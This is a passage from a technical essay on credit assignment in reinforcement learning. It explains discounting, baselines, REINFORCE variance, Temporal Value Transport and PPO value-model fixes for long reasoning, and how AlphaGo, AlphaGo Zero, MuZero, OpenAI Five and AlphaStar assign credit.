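Hung and colleagues distinguished remembering something across a long delay from assigning credit across that delay. In one task, the agent saw a coloured square, collected apples for 30 seconds, and then had to pick the matching colour out of four. An agent with an external memory learned this at γ = 0.96, and needed about the same number of episodes for any delay from 0 to 60 seconds. The task required a good memory but no long-term credit assignment, because the agent saw the square without having to act, and chose the colour just before the reward.

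They then hid the square in a two-room maze, so the agent had to look for it. When the apples were worth nothing, memory agents with γ close to 1 learned to search. When each apple was worth 1 point, an agent with γ = 0.998 learned slowly. At 5 points per apple, none of the standard agents learned to search. The memory agent with γ = 0.96 averaged about 4.5 points out of 10 for its choice of colour, compared with 3.25 for random guessing, because it sometimes found the square by accident.

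In Key-to-Door, the standard agents learned to fetch the key only when the apple rewards varied little. To separate the effect of variance from that of reward size, Hung and colleagues compared a fixed number of 5-point apples with a random number that had the same average. The fixed number slowed learning somewhat, mostly while the agent was still learning to collect all the apples. The random number impaired learning far more. So for agents with a long horizon, the main obstacle was the unpredictability of the apple rewards, not their size or the delay alone.

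Their remedy, Temporal Value Transport, uses the agent's memory to skip over the apples:

1. The agent stores a compressed record of every step.
2. At the door, it searches these records for anything that helps it predict the coming reward. Records from the key room are useful because they reveal whether it picked up the key.
3. If it retrieves a record strongly enough, it multiplies the reward it now predicts by 0.9 and by the share of attention on that record. It adds the result to the reward at the remembered step. It skips the most recent 25 steps, which ordinary discounting already covers.
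4. It then trains as usual, with γ = 0.96.

If the agent expects 10 points at the door and all its attention is on the moment it took the key, that moment gets an extra 9 points. With this method, the agent learned to fetch the key reliably and, even with a 60-second delay, to look for the hidden square. In the key room, the variance of its learning target was nearly a hundred times lower than that of the undiscounted return. The method could also carry value back twice in a row, in a task where the key opened a door to a coloured square that the agent had to match later.

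The agent has to open the door a few times by luck before the method can learn to connect the key with the door. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that requires a long sequence of correct actions before the first reward, the mechanism never started working. On tasks that need only short-term credit, irrelevant memories can give the wrong actions credit, and the agent did slightly worse on one such task. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that the method doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the best. This is a weakness because a memory can help predict a reward without being related to its cause.

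### Long chains of reasoning

Language-model training commonly uses γ = 1, so discounting does not change the goal. But the trace parameter λ can keep the final reward from reaching early tokens. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) studies this problem in PPO, where λ is typically 0.95. Since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, a token 100 places before the end gets only 0.6% of the final reward directly. At 1,000 places the share is about 5 × 10⁻²³, and reasoning models often write answers much longer than 1,000 tokens.

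This would do little harm if the value model, the network that predicts the final reward from a partial answer, were already accurate. A good step would raise the prediction at once, just as taking the key does. But PPO normally trains the value model with the same λ, so for early tokens the training target consists almost entirely of the model's own later predictions. With λ = 0.95, information moves back only about 20 tokens on average in each round of training.

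Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B, an open language model, on competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With standard PPO, the model's answers soon became much shorter and its scores fell. They traced the shortening to how the value model was initialized. Developers usually initialize it as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only complete answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. Its predictions therefore rise as an answer goes on, so the tokens seem better than expected, especially the early ones. They argue that this bias towards early tokens made the model write shorter answers.

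They made two changes. They trained the value model in advance on answers from the starting policy, and used λ = 1 for the value model while keeping a lower λ for the policy. The scores below are the percentage of problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the model solved on a single attempt with a context limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Value model trained in advance | λ for value model | λ for policy | AIME score |
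|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

The improved method reached 48.8 with a limit of 16,000 tokens. GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same credit, scored 35.8 at the shorter limit and 38.9 at the longer one.

The policy did worst with λ = 1, where all the randomness in the rest of the answer affects each token's credit. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the value model tolerates this noise better because it is learning to predict an average. They also argue that using different λs for the policy and the value model adds no bias. This is true of the value that the policy update subtracts as a baseline, but with any λ below 1, errors in the predicted values of later states still bias the policy's credit estimates.

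The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from fixing the decay. It has no result for a value model trained in advance and then updated with λ = 0.95, so the jump from 5.6 to over 40 reflects both changes. Training the value model in advance clearly mattered a lot, because it was enough to stop the answers from collapsing in length.

### Blame for nearby actions

Suppose the agent loses 1 point at step 10 of every episode, whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, a rule based on closeness in time gives the action at step 9 a credit of −0.9, the action at step 8 a credit of −0.81, and so on, although none of these actions affected the loss.

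In policy-gradient training, this false blame cancels out over many episodes. Suppose the agent turns left at step 9 in 90% of episodes and right in the other 10%. The update changes an action's score in proportion to its credit and to how unlikely the action was. For the same blame, it therefore lowers left's score by 0.1 units in 90% of episodes and right's by 0.9 units in 10%. Both average 0.09 units per episode, so the false blame adds noise but doesn't make the agent favour either turn over time. A cruder rule that lowered the chosen action's score by the same amount each time would lower left's score nine times as much as right's, and so discourage whatever the agent did most often.

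A good baseline solves the problem in both cases. If the agent expects to lose the point, the baseline at step 9 is −0.9, and the credit for turning either way is 0 in every episode.

But a baseline can remove only what the agent can predict. If the penalty arrives in a random half of episodes, the baseline is −0.45 and the credit is +0.45 or −0.45, so the average is right but the noise remains. A baseline also can't restore credit that discounting has removed. If an action 100 steps earlier had caused the penalty, it would still get only 0.003% of the blame.

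A baseline also doesn't stop the agent from putting off a penalty it can't avoid. Delaying the penalty from the next step to ten steps after that reduces its discounted size from 0.9 to 0.31. The agent therefore gets positive credit for stalling, and even a perfect baseline leaves this credit in place because stalling is better under the discounted goal.

### Prior knowledge of likely causes

People and animals don't rely on closeness in time alone. Hung and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned a sequence of actions that led to a reward. They normally mastered the early actions first, but when they were distracted, they first mastered the actions closest to the reward.

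Rats can connect an illness with something they consumed much earlier. In 1966, John Garcia and colleagues gave rats sweetened water and later made them ill. The rats then avoided the sweet taste, even when the illness came about an hour after they drank. In another experiment, a light flashed and a device clicked each time rats licked sweet water. Rats that were made ill afterward learned to avoid the taste but not the light and noise, while rats that were given electric shocks learned to avoid the light and noise but not the taste.

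The taste, the light and the noise occurred together, so closeness in time can't explain the difference. The usual explanation is that rats are predisposed to link illness with food, and pain with things they see and hear. This lets them ignore most of what happened between a meal and an illness. In these experiments, however, they drew the wrong conclusion, because drugs or radiation caused the illness, not the water.

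## Giving every move the result of the game

Uniform credit uses the final result of an episode as the learning signal for every action in it, so the first move of a won game gets as much credit as the last. Under fairly mild conditions this is right on average, but it makes learning noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the episode.

### MENACE

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) described the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, or MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). MENACE always moved first. It had 287 boxes, one for each position it could face, counting rotations and reflections as the same. Each box held coloured beads, and each colour stood for a free square. To choose a move, the operator shook and tilted the box for the current position, and the colour of the first bead to reach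 the front gave the move.

After the game, the operator made the same change to every box the machine had used. A win added three beads of the colour played, a draw added one, and a loss took one away.

The box for the first move started with four beads of each colour, the boxes for the second move with three, those for the third with two, and those for the fourth with one. Chalkdust's *Menace* explains that the machine needed no boxes for a fifth move because only one square is then free. Symmetry leaves three different opening moves (corner, side and centre), so the first box held 12 beads. At the fourth move three squares are free, so each box held three beads unless symmetry made two of the squares equivalent.

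The table shows the chance of repeating a move after one game.

| Box | Before | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| Fourth move | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 2 (0%) |

A win raises the late move's chance by 33 percentage points and the early move's by 13. A single loss removes the late move permanently, because the box has no bead of that colour left. Michie deliberately made the late boxes easier to change, because he thought the most recent choices were probably the most responsible for the result. MENACE therefore gave every move the same reward, but the reward had more effect on moves closer to the end of the game.

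A move that makes no difference to the result also gains no share of the beads on average, although luck can push its share up or down. Suppose all three opening moves were equally good and MENACE won every game. After the first win, the colour it played makes up 7/15 of the box and each of the other two makes up 4/15. Each colour was equally likely to be played, so its average share is (7 + 4 + 4)/45, or 1/3, the same as before the game. This holds for any mixture of beads, because a common colour is rewarded more often but each reward raises its share by less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

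Michie later simulated the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer and changed the rule so that moves further from the end of the game got weaker rewards. An opening move therefore got more blame for a quick defeat than for a slow one. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. When one side learned against random play, it never became infallible. Michie attributed this to rewards so strong that the program settled on moves after too little evidence. He then added an early form of baseline, in which the program compared each result with a running average of past results, so that a draw counted as good for a player that usually lost and as bad for one that usually won.

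### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave uniform credit a general form that works with neural networks. The method, REINFORCE, is the basic policy-gradient algorithm. In the version for episodes, the agent gets a single reward r at the end and then changes each parameter w of its policy by

Δw = α (r − b) (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T).

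Here α is the step size, b is a baseline and T is the number of steps. The term eₜ measures how much a small increase in w would have raised the log-probability of the action the agent took at step t. The factor (r − b) is the same for every step, so every action is given the same result. A program can keep a running total of eₜ for each parameter and multiply it by (r − b) when the episode ends, so it doesn't need to store the episode.

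Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, where raising the score w makes left more likely and p is the current probability of left. Then e is 1 − p if the agent goes left and −p if it goes right. Rare actions therefore cause larger changes than common ones, which plays the same role as the shrinking effect of each bead in MENACE.

### Why it is right on average

Credit for irrelevant actions cancels out, just as blame for an unavoidable penalty does. An irrelevant turn is as common in won episodes as in lost ones, and the more often an agent takes it, the less its score changes each time.

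By contrast, an agent that holds the key tries the door in every win and in none of the losses, so no losses cancel the credit that this decision gets from the wins.

We can check this for the whole task. With every choice at probability 1/2, a quarter of episodes succeed, and in each of those, the scores for taking the key and trying the door both rise by 1/2. Over all episodes, the average change is 1/8 for each of these two actions and 0 for the eight steps in between. Crediting each action with its true advantage would produce the same averages. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action also leaves them unchanged, because the average of e is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0.

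Williams proved the general result by treating an episode of T steps as a single decision made by T linked copies of the network, one for each step. The reward then follows the decision without delay, and the proof for that case is short. The update for the real network is the sum of the updates for its copies. If every parameter has the same step size, the average update points exactly along the gradient of the expected reward. The length of the delay doesn't affect this result, so a key picked up 999 steps before the door gets the same average credit as one picked up nine steps before. Any rule that discounts by closeness in time would give the earlier key less credit.

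Williams pointed to a simple two-action version of the method whose average step favours the better action. It always ends up choosing one action every time, and it has some chance of settling on the worse one. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 0.5. Without a baseline, the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it has just taken, and a chance run of B's can make A so rare that the agent hardly tries it again. With a baseline of 0.75, choosing A raises A's probability and choosing B lowers B's, so every step favours A.

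### The price in noise

Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally slow even when it succeeded. The episodic version was especially slow, which did not surprise him, because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

In the key-and-door task, the agent's first success changes ten scores by the same amount, but only two of those changes are useful and the other eight are random. Later successes repeat the two useful changes, while the other eight go up and down and slowly average out.

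We can calculate how slowly by treating the update as an arrow with one coordinate for each score. The signal is the average arrow, and its squared length is 2 × (1/8)², or 1/32. The noise is the variance of the update, summed over all the scores. Each irrelevant step contributes 1/16, and the key and the door together contribute 3/32. With n irrelevant steps, the agent therefore has to average 2n + 3 episodes to bring the noise down to the signal's squared length.

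| Irrelevant steps | Final result, no baseline | Final result minus value | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 episodes | about 10 | under 1 |
| 98 | 199 | about 100 | under 1 |
| 998 | 1,999 | about 1,000 | under 1 |

A perfect baseline halves the noise, but the number of episodes needed still grows in proportion to episode length. Assigning credit by the true advantages would avoid this problem, because irrelevant steps would always get a credit of 0.

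In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans, Ho and colleagues derived the same growth for neural networks, where all steps share one set of parameters. If each action is only weakly correlated with the return, the variance of the update is roughly the variance of the return times the variance of e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T. The e's are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum grows almost linearly with T. Discounting and value functions can limit this growth, but both can add bias.

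Their alternative, evolution strategies, avoids this growth in variance by assigning credit even more coarsely. It adds random noise to the network's parameters before the episode, plays the whole episode with the altered network, and credits the alteration with the final result. Because the method draws its noise once per episode instead of once per action, the number of steps doesn't affect the variance. Evolution strategies matched the final performance of A3C, a policy-gradient method of the time, on most Atari games, but needed 3 to 10 times as much data.

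When rewards arrive throughout an episode, a simpler improvement is to leave out of each action's credit any rewards that came before it, since the action can't have affected them. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* cites earlier proofs that the variance of plain REINFORCE grows polynomially with episode length, while the version that drops earlier rewards avoids this growth.

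The proofs this 2019 paper cites do not help in a board game, however, because the only reward comes at the end. There are no earlier rewards to drop, so the two versions are identical.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's episode *Eric Jang*, Jang, a robotics researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, gives an example from Go. Two equally strong players play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51 games. Suppose that player played as usual in all but one game, where it happened to find a better move. Training it to imitate the winners then gives it one useful example among thousands of moves from which it learns nothing.

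Jang says the variance grows with the square of the number of steps, while Salimans and colleagues find nearly linear growth. Both can be right, depending on the rewards. If every step gives its own noisy reward, the variance of the return also grows with length, and multiplying the two sources of growth gives a square. In Go, the result is +1 or −1, so its variance is at most 1 however long the game lasts.

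### AlphaGo's policy training

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its training. The team first trained a network on about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and it reached 57% accuracy on positions it had not seen.

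They then copied this network and improved the copy with REINFORCE. In each game, the current network played against an earlier version of itself, drawn at random from a pool. They added the current version to the pool every 500 rounds of training. Varied opponents kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version.

The reward was 0 until the end of the game, then z = +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. For each move aₜ in position sₜ, the update to the network's parameters ρ was

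Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(aₜ | sₜ) / ∂ρ.

A typical game of Go has about 150 moves, and training weighted every move a player made by the same z, the result of the game. Brilliant moves in a lost game therefore counted as bad, and blunders in a won game counted as good.

Silver and colleagues used a baseline of zero on the first pass through training. This was probably reasonable, because a player that meets opponents of similar strength wins about half its games, so its average result is about 0. On the second pass, they replaced z with z − v(sₜ), where v is the value network's prediction of the result. If a player is well ahead, with v = 0.8, a win gives its move a credit of +0.2 and a loss gives it −1.8. They report that the change brought a small improvement.

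The training used 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, and took one day on 50 graphics processors. The trained network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation-trained network it had started from. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without using any search, while Pachi simulated 100,000 games for each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

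These results show that uniform credit can produce large gains over games of this length, but the improved network did not choose moves in the finished program. AlphaGo used its networks to guide a search through possible continuations, which worked better with move suggestions from the weaker, imitation-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning favors the single best one. The stronger network instead played the games used to train the value network.

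### One result shared by many positions

The value network had to predict the winner from a single position. Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, labeling every position with the final result, but the network memorized the results instead of learning to evaluate positions.

Consecutive positions differ by a single stone, but all the positions in a game have the same label, so a network that recognizes the game can label every position in it correctly. The human data set had 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 separate results to learn from, because each game's result labeled about 184 positions.

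To fix this, the researchers generated a new set of more than 30 million positions, each from a different game:

1. They picked a random move number between 1 and 450.
2. The imitation-trained network played both sides up to that point, and then the program made one random legal move.
3. The network trained by reinforcement learning played both sides for the rest of the game.
4. They kept only the position after the random move, labelled with the final result.

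| Training data | Error on training positions | Error on test positions |
|---|---|---|
| Every position from human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each self-play game | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The gap between training and test mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.008. The new games came from self-play and there were far more of them, so more than one thing changed. But we would expect the higher training error if the network could no longer memorize results.

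Policy training also gave many similar positions the same result, but each batch came from new games, so the network had no fixed set of results to memorize. Giving every move in a game the same result still made the updates noisy. Using only one position from each game, as the value network's training did, would have wasted the rest.

### What made the rule work in Go

Go suits uniform credit unusually well. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, every game has a clear end, and winning is the only goal. Programs can also play millions of games against themselves, and AlphaGo had human games to start from. *AlphaGo and game-playing* (Maddison, 2021), a lecture by one of AlphaGo's developers, limits the scope of its methods to two-player, zero-sum games with finitely many states and no uncertainty. Uniform credit alone has weaker requirements. Some of Go's advantages make the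 average update correct, while others only keep the noise manageable.

Giving every move the final result works only if episodes have clear ends and no action affects the rewards of a later episode. If the agent picked up the key in one episode and used it in the next, the decision to take the key would never get credit for the reward, however many episodes the agent played. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* calls the division into episodes a strong assumption about which rewards belong to which actions, and points out that an animal can't divide its life into unrelated episodes. It also argues that the noise averages out only if the agent keeps returning to the same situations. This is easy in Go, because every game starts from an empty board.

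The rules also have to stay the same while the agent averages its results. Williams assumed this, but AlphaGo's opponents changed as the pool grew, so each update was correct for the opponents at the time. Slow changes like this do little harm, but if the rules changed every few games, the agent would be averaging results from different problems.

The proof also requires the games to come from the current policy, as they automatically do in self-play. Suppose an agent that now turns left half the time learns from old records in which it turned left 90% of the time. The turn doesn't affect the result, but each left turn in a won game raises the score for turning left by 0.5, and each right turn lowers it by 0.5. The average change per win is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.4, so the agent drifts back towards its old habit. Reusing old games therefore requires a correction for how often the old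 policy chose each action.

The average update is correct even when the agent lacks full information. In the earlier example, credit was impossible to determine because a hidden coin controlled the recorded choices. A REINFORCE agent chooses at random, with probabilities that depend only on what it sees, so nothing hidden can influence its choices in this way. Hidden cards or dice would add luck to the results, and hidden cards would also limit how well any policy could play, but the average update would still point in the direction that improves the policy fastest.

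Having a single goal also helps mainly by reducing noise. REINFORCE works to raise the expected total reward, whatever rewards make up that total. If the program earned points for an unrelated task during each game, its average updates for Go moves would stay the same, but individual updates would also vary with its luck in the other task, as they do with the apples between the key and the door.

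Self-play makes up for the remaining noise by producing many games quickly. A robot that needed one minute per episode would have to run continuously for almost two and a half years to match AlphaGo's 1.28 million games. Self-play also provides a steady supply of both wins and losses, because the opponent is about as good as the learner at every stage.

For the same reason, AlphaGo did not need a good starting policy to get its first wins. Starting from human play left it with less to learn through noisy updates. It may also have affected the final policy, since a method that follows the gradient can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play but replaced uniform credit with a separate target for each move, computed by tree search.

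## How later game-playing systems assign credit

Policy training in the original AlphaGo rewarded every move of a won game and punished every move of a lost one. AlphaGo Zero and the programs built on it use the final result to learn how good positions are. They learn which moves to play by searching ahead and comparing the possible moves in each position.

### AlphaGo Zero's two targets

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a position s, it outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, where +1 means a certain win and −1 a certain loss. The program plays against itself and stores three things for each position: the position, a set of move probabilities π from a tree search, and the final result z. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the loss that training reduces:

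l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** trains the value output. z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, so within a game it changes only in sign, with the point of view. This is the one part of the loss that treats a whole game alike.
- **−Σₐ πₐ log pₐ** trains the policy output. It is smallest when p equals π, so it pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The result of the game does not appear in it.
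- **c‖θ‖²** keeps the network's parameters θ small to limit overfitting, and assigns no credit.

The search runs 1,600 simulations for each move. Every simulation has three stages:

1. From the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely visited.
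2. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, the network supplies p and v for it.
3. It adds v to the average of every move along the path, with the sign adjusted for each player, and adds 1 to their visit counts.

Moves that lead to good positions therefore get more visits. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, πₐ is move a's share of the visits. After that, nearly all of π's weight is on the most visited move.

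### A good move in a lost game

Suppose a position early in the game has three possible moves. The network gives A the highest probability, but the search finds that B is better. The program plays B, makes a mistake much later and loses. Each move has a score, which the network converts into a probability. The last two columns compare how training would change each score, before the change is multiplied by the step size.

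| Move | Network's p | Visits | Search's π | Change towards search, π − p | Change under uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 240 | 0.15 | −0.35 | +0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,200 | 0.75 | +0.45 | −0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | 160 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |

AlphaGo Zero's training makes move B more likely even though the program lost the game. Equal credit for every move, without a baseline, would make B less likely, and correcting that error would take many more games. The search target doesn't depend on which move the program played. With these visit counts, the program would play A 15% of the time, and training would still favour B. The policy stops changing once the network's move probabilities, p, match the search probabilities, π.

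Losing the game does affect the value output. If v was +0.2 for this position, the target of −1 pulls it down, even though the position was good. The opponent is to move after B, so that position gets a target of +1, and B will look slightly worse in later searches. This error averages out over many games.

The final result is still necessary because the search can be wrong. If the search gave the most visits to the move that lost the game, the policy target reinforces that mistake. Only the value output is trained on the game's result. As its evaluations improve, later searches give the move fewer visits, and the policy learns to give it a lower probability.

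### What the comparison requires

A search must be able to return to a position and try a different move. AlphaGo Zero can do this because it has the exact rules of Go, which determine the legal moves, the position after each move and the final score.

In the ten-step key-and-door task, a program given the rules could try all 1,024 sequences of choices and work out what the key is for without any learning. If a thousand steps separated the key from the door, the program could not search that far ahead. It would have to rely on an estimate of the value of holding the key, so tree search also depends on bootstrapping.

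Search also takes a lot of computation. At 1,600 simulations per move, a 150-move game takes 240,000 simulations, while REINFORCE runs its network only once per move. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training.

AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The network's design had also changed, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment. When Silver and colleagues trained different designs on the same games, switching to a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

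A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached 3,055 Elo without searching during play. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144 with search. So a network trained to imitate searches can become a strong player without searching, although search added over 2,000 points to its rating.

The quality of the target also depends on which moves the search considers. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) restricted the search to certain moves in some training runs. Excluded moves got a target of 0, so training made them less likely even though the search had not compared them with other moves. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's suggestions at the start of each search, so every move has some chance of being considered.

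### Better targets for the value output

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other games with a program called AlphaZero. The value target was still the game's final result, with a draw counted as 0.

The value target is much scarcer than the policy target. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes that the search gives a policy target immediately, while the value target is available only when the game ends. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that each position gets a new policy target, but a whole game provides only one independent value target, which is noisy.

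The original AlphaGo's value network memorized game results when it trained on many positions from each game. AlphaGo Zero's first run trained on an average of about 290 positions per game, counting repeats, but it drew them from the latest 500,000 games, so new results kept replacing old ones.

*Targeted Search Control* instead starts self-play games from positions throughout the game tree. These games are shorter, so the program finishes more of them. In Go on a 9×9 board, the number of games per learning step rose from about 75 to over 147. The paper suggests that the extra independent results may make the value function more accurate.

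Other systems stop relying on the final result alone. *A0C* (2018), which adapted AlphaZero to continuous actions, calls the result an unbiased but high-variance target and replaces it with the search's own estimate of the position's value. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) mixes the two kinds of target:

zₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v̄ₜ₊₁ + λzₜ₊₁]

Here v̄ is the search's value estimate, and λ sets how much weight the target gives to what happened later in the game rather than to that estimate. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) uses a fixed number of discounted rewards followed by the network's prediction as its target.

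The chess system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes closeness in time into account by weakening the game's result as a training target for positions far from the end. It also blends a little of the search's estimate into the target. The aim was to make the program win sooner from winning positions, but it is unresolved whether this helps. These changes affect how the program learns to evaluate positions, while the policy still learns by comparing moves.

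### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that doesn't need a simulator. It learns a model that predicts the reward, policy and value after a series of hypothetical actions, without having to reconstruct the board or screen. MuZero searches with this model and, like AlphaZero, trains its policy on the search's visit counts. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

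For board games, MuZero's value target is the undiscounted final result. For Atari video games, which give rewards throughout and can last half an hour, the target is the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate, ν:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀, with γ = 0.997

MuZero chooses an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so the ten rewards in its training target cover two-thirds of a second. With a discount of 0.997 per action, the effective horizon is 333 actions, or about 22 seconds. Since 0.997¹⁰ is 0.97, about 97% of the total discount weight falls on rewards after the first ten, which the target includes only through the search's value estimate.

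To test how much the search helped, the researchers replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, a bootstrapping method that learns the value of each action without a search. With the same network size and amount of training, this version learned *Ms. Pacman* more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They suggest that the search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's high-bias, high-variance targets, though they ran this comparison on only one game. MuZero also learned to play *Ms. Pacman* well with only six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight actions.

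Old experience is easier to reuse when a program learns from search results. REINFORCE has to correct for how often an old policy chose each action, but a program that learns from search can search a stored position again with its latest network. MuZero Reanalyze, a variant of MuZero, did this for 80% of its updates. With 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731%, where 100% is a human tester's score. The best earlier method that learned without a model had a median of 431%.

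Search did not solve exploration. MuZero scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI Five acts every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times per game. It learns with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and generalized advantage estimation, without tree search.

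The OpenAI Five researchers set the discount factor γ by choosing a horizon in game time, H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ). They raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the resulting γ as 1 − 1/6300. In a later training run, called Rerun, they raised the horizon from 180 to 360 seconds.

| Horizon | Where used | γ | Reward left after 10 minutes | After 45 minutes |
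|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | Start of OpenAI Five | 0.9978 | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 180 s | Start of Rerun | 0.9993 | 3.6% | 0.00003% |
| 360 s | End of Rerun | 0.9996 | 19% | 0.06% |
| 840 s | End of OpenAI Five | 0.99984 | 49% | 4% |

The trace parameter, λ = 0.95, gave a much shorter horizon. An action's credit came mostly from the prediction errors of the next 20 or so steps, which is less than three seconds. Training also cut each game into 34-second segments, and anything that happened after a segment ended could affect the credit for actions in it only by changing the value function's predictions.

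OpenAI Five also got rewards long before the end of the game. It earned 5 points for winning, but also points for gold, experience and damage to buildings, and it lost a point when a hero died. In a small experiment without these extra rewards, the agent learned far more slowly but still consistently beat a scripted opponent. It seemed to play worse early in the game, but it had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. We would expect this if moves far from the end got little credit for the result.

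Credit also had to be divided among the five heroes. A setting called team spirit, τ, gave each hero (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. The researchers started τ at 0.3, because sharing rewards added noise while the heroes were learning basic skills, and raised it to 1 so that the heroes would learn to maximize the team's reward.

When the researchers continued training an agent that had used a 180-second horizon, longer horizons improved its win rate, with diminishing returns. They conclude that the method can assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes. The evidence is indirect, since a longer horizon also brings the training objective closer to winning the game, and the extra rewards during the game provide many shorter links between actions and rewards. The longest horizon also proved unnecessary, since Rerun never went beyond 360 seconds and won over 98%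 of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II players build an economy and command armies while seeing only part of the map. AlphaStar, a system that plays the game, was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They did not discount these rewards, because the true goal was to win. AlphaStar also received smaller rewards for following strategies from human games.

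They avoided search because of the difficulty of planning with an imperfect model. AlphaStar's value function learns with TD(λ). Its policy learns from two estimates of the return: V-trace, which reduces the influence of actions that the current policy has become less likely to choose, and a new method called UPGO. In UPGO, the return is

- Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action was at least as good as expected
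- Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise.

Suppose a good action raises the value from 0 to 0.2, but the next action is a blunder that lowers it to −0.4, and AlphaStar loses. If credit depended on the final result, the good action would get −1 − 0 = −1. UPGO stops counting just before the blunder and gives the good action 0.2 − 0 = +0.2. This keeps later mistakes from reducing a good action's credit, much as AlphaGo Zero's search target does, but without comparing alternatives. UPGO is also lopsided, because an action still gets credit for good play that follows it.

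In a simplified test against fixed opponents, the agent won 49% of games with V-trace alone, 73% with TD(λ) added and 82% with UPGO as well. The accuracy of the value function mattered even more. During training, the value function took the opponent's information as input as well as AlphaStar's own. Without the opponent's information, the win rate fell from 82% to 22%.

### The systems compared

| System | Policy signal | Value signal | Discount (γ) | Search in training |
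|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Final result, later minus predicted value | Final result | None | No |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Search visit counts | Final result | None | Yes, with the rules |
| MuZero, board games | Search visit counts | Final result | None | Yes, with a learned model |
| MuZero, Atari | Search visit counts | Ten rewards, then search value | 0.997 | Yes, with a learned model |
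| OpenAI Five | Generalized advantage estimation | Rewards in a segment, then predicted value | 0.9978 to 0.99984 | No |
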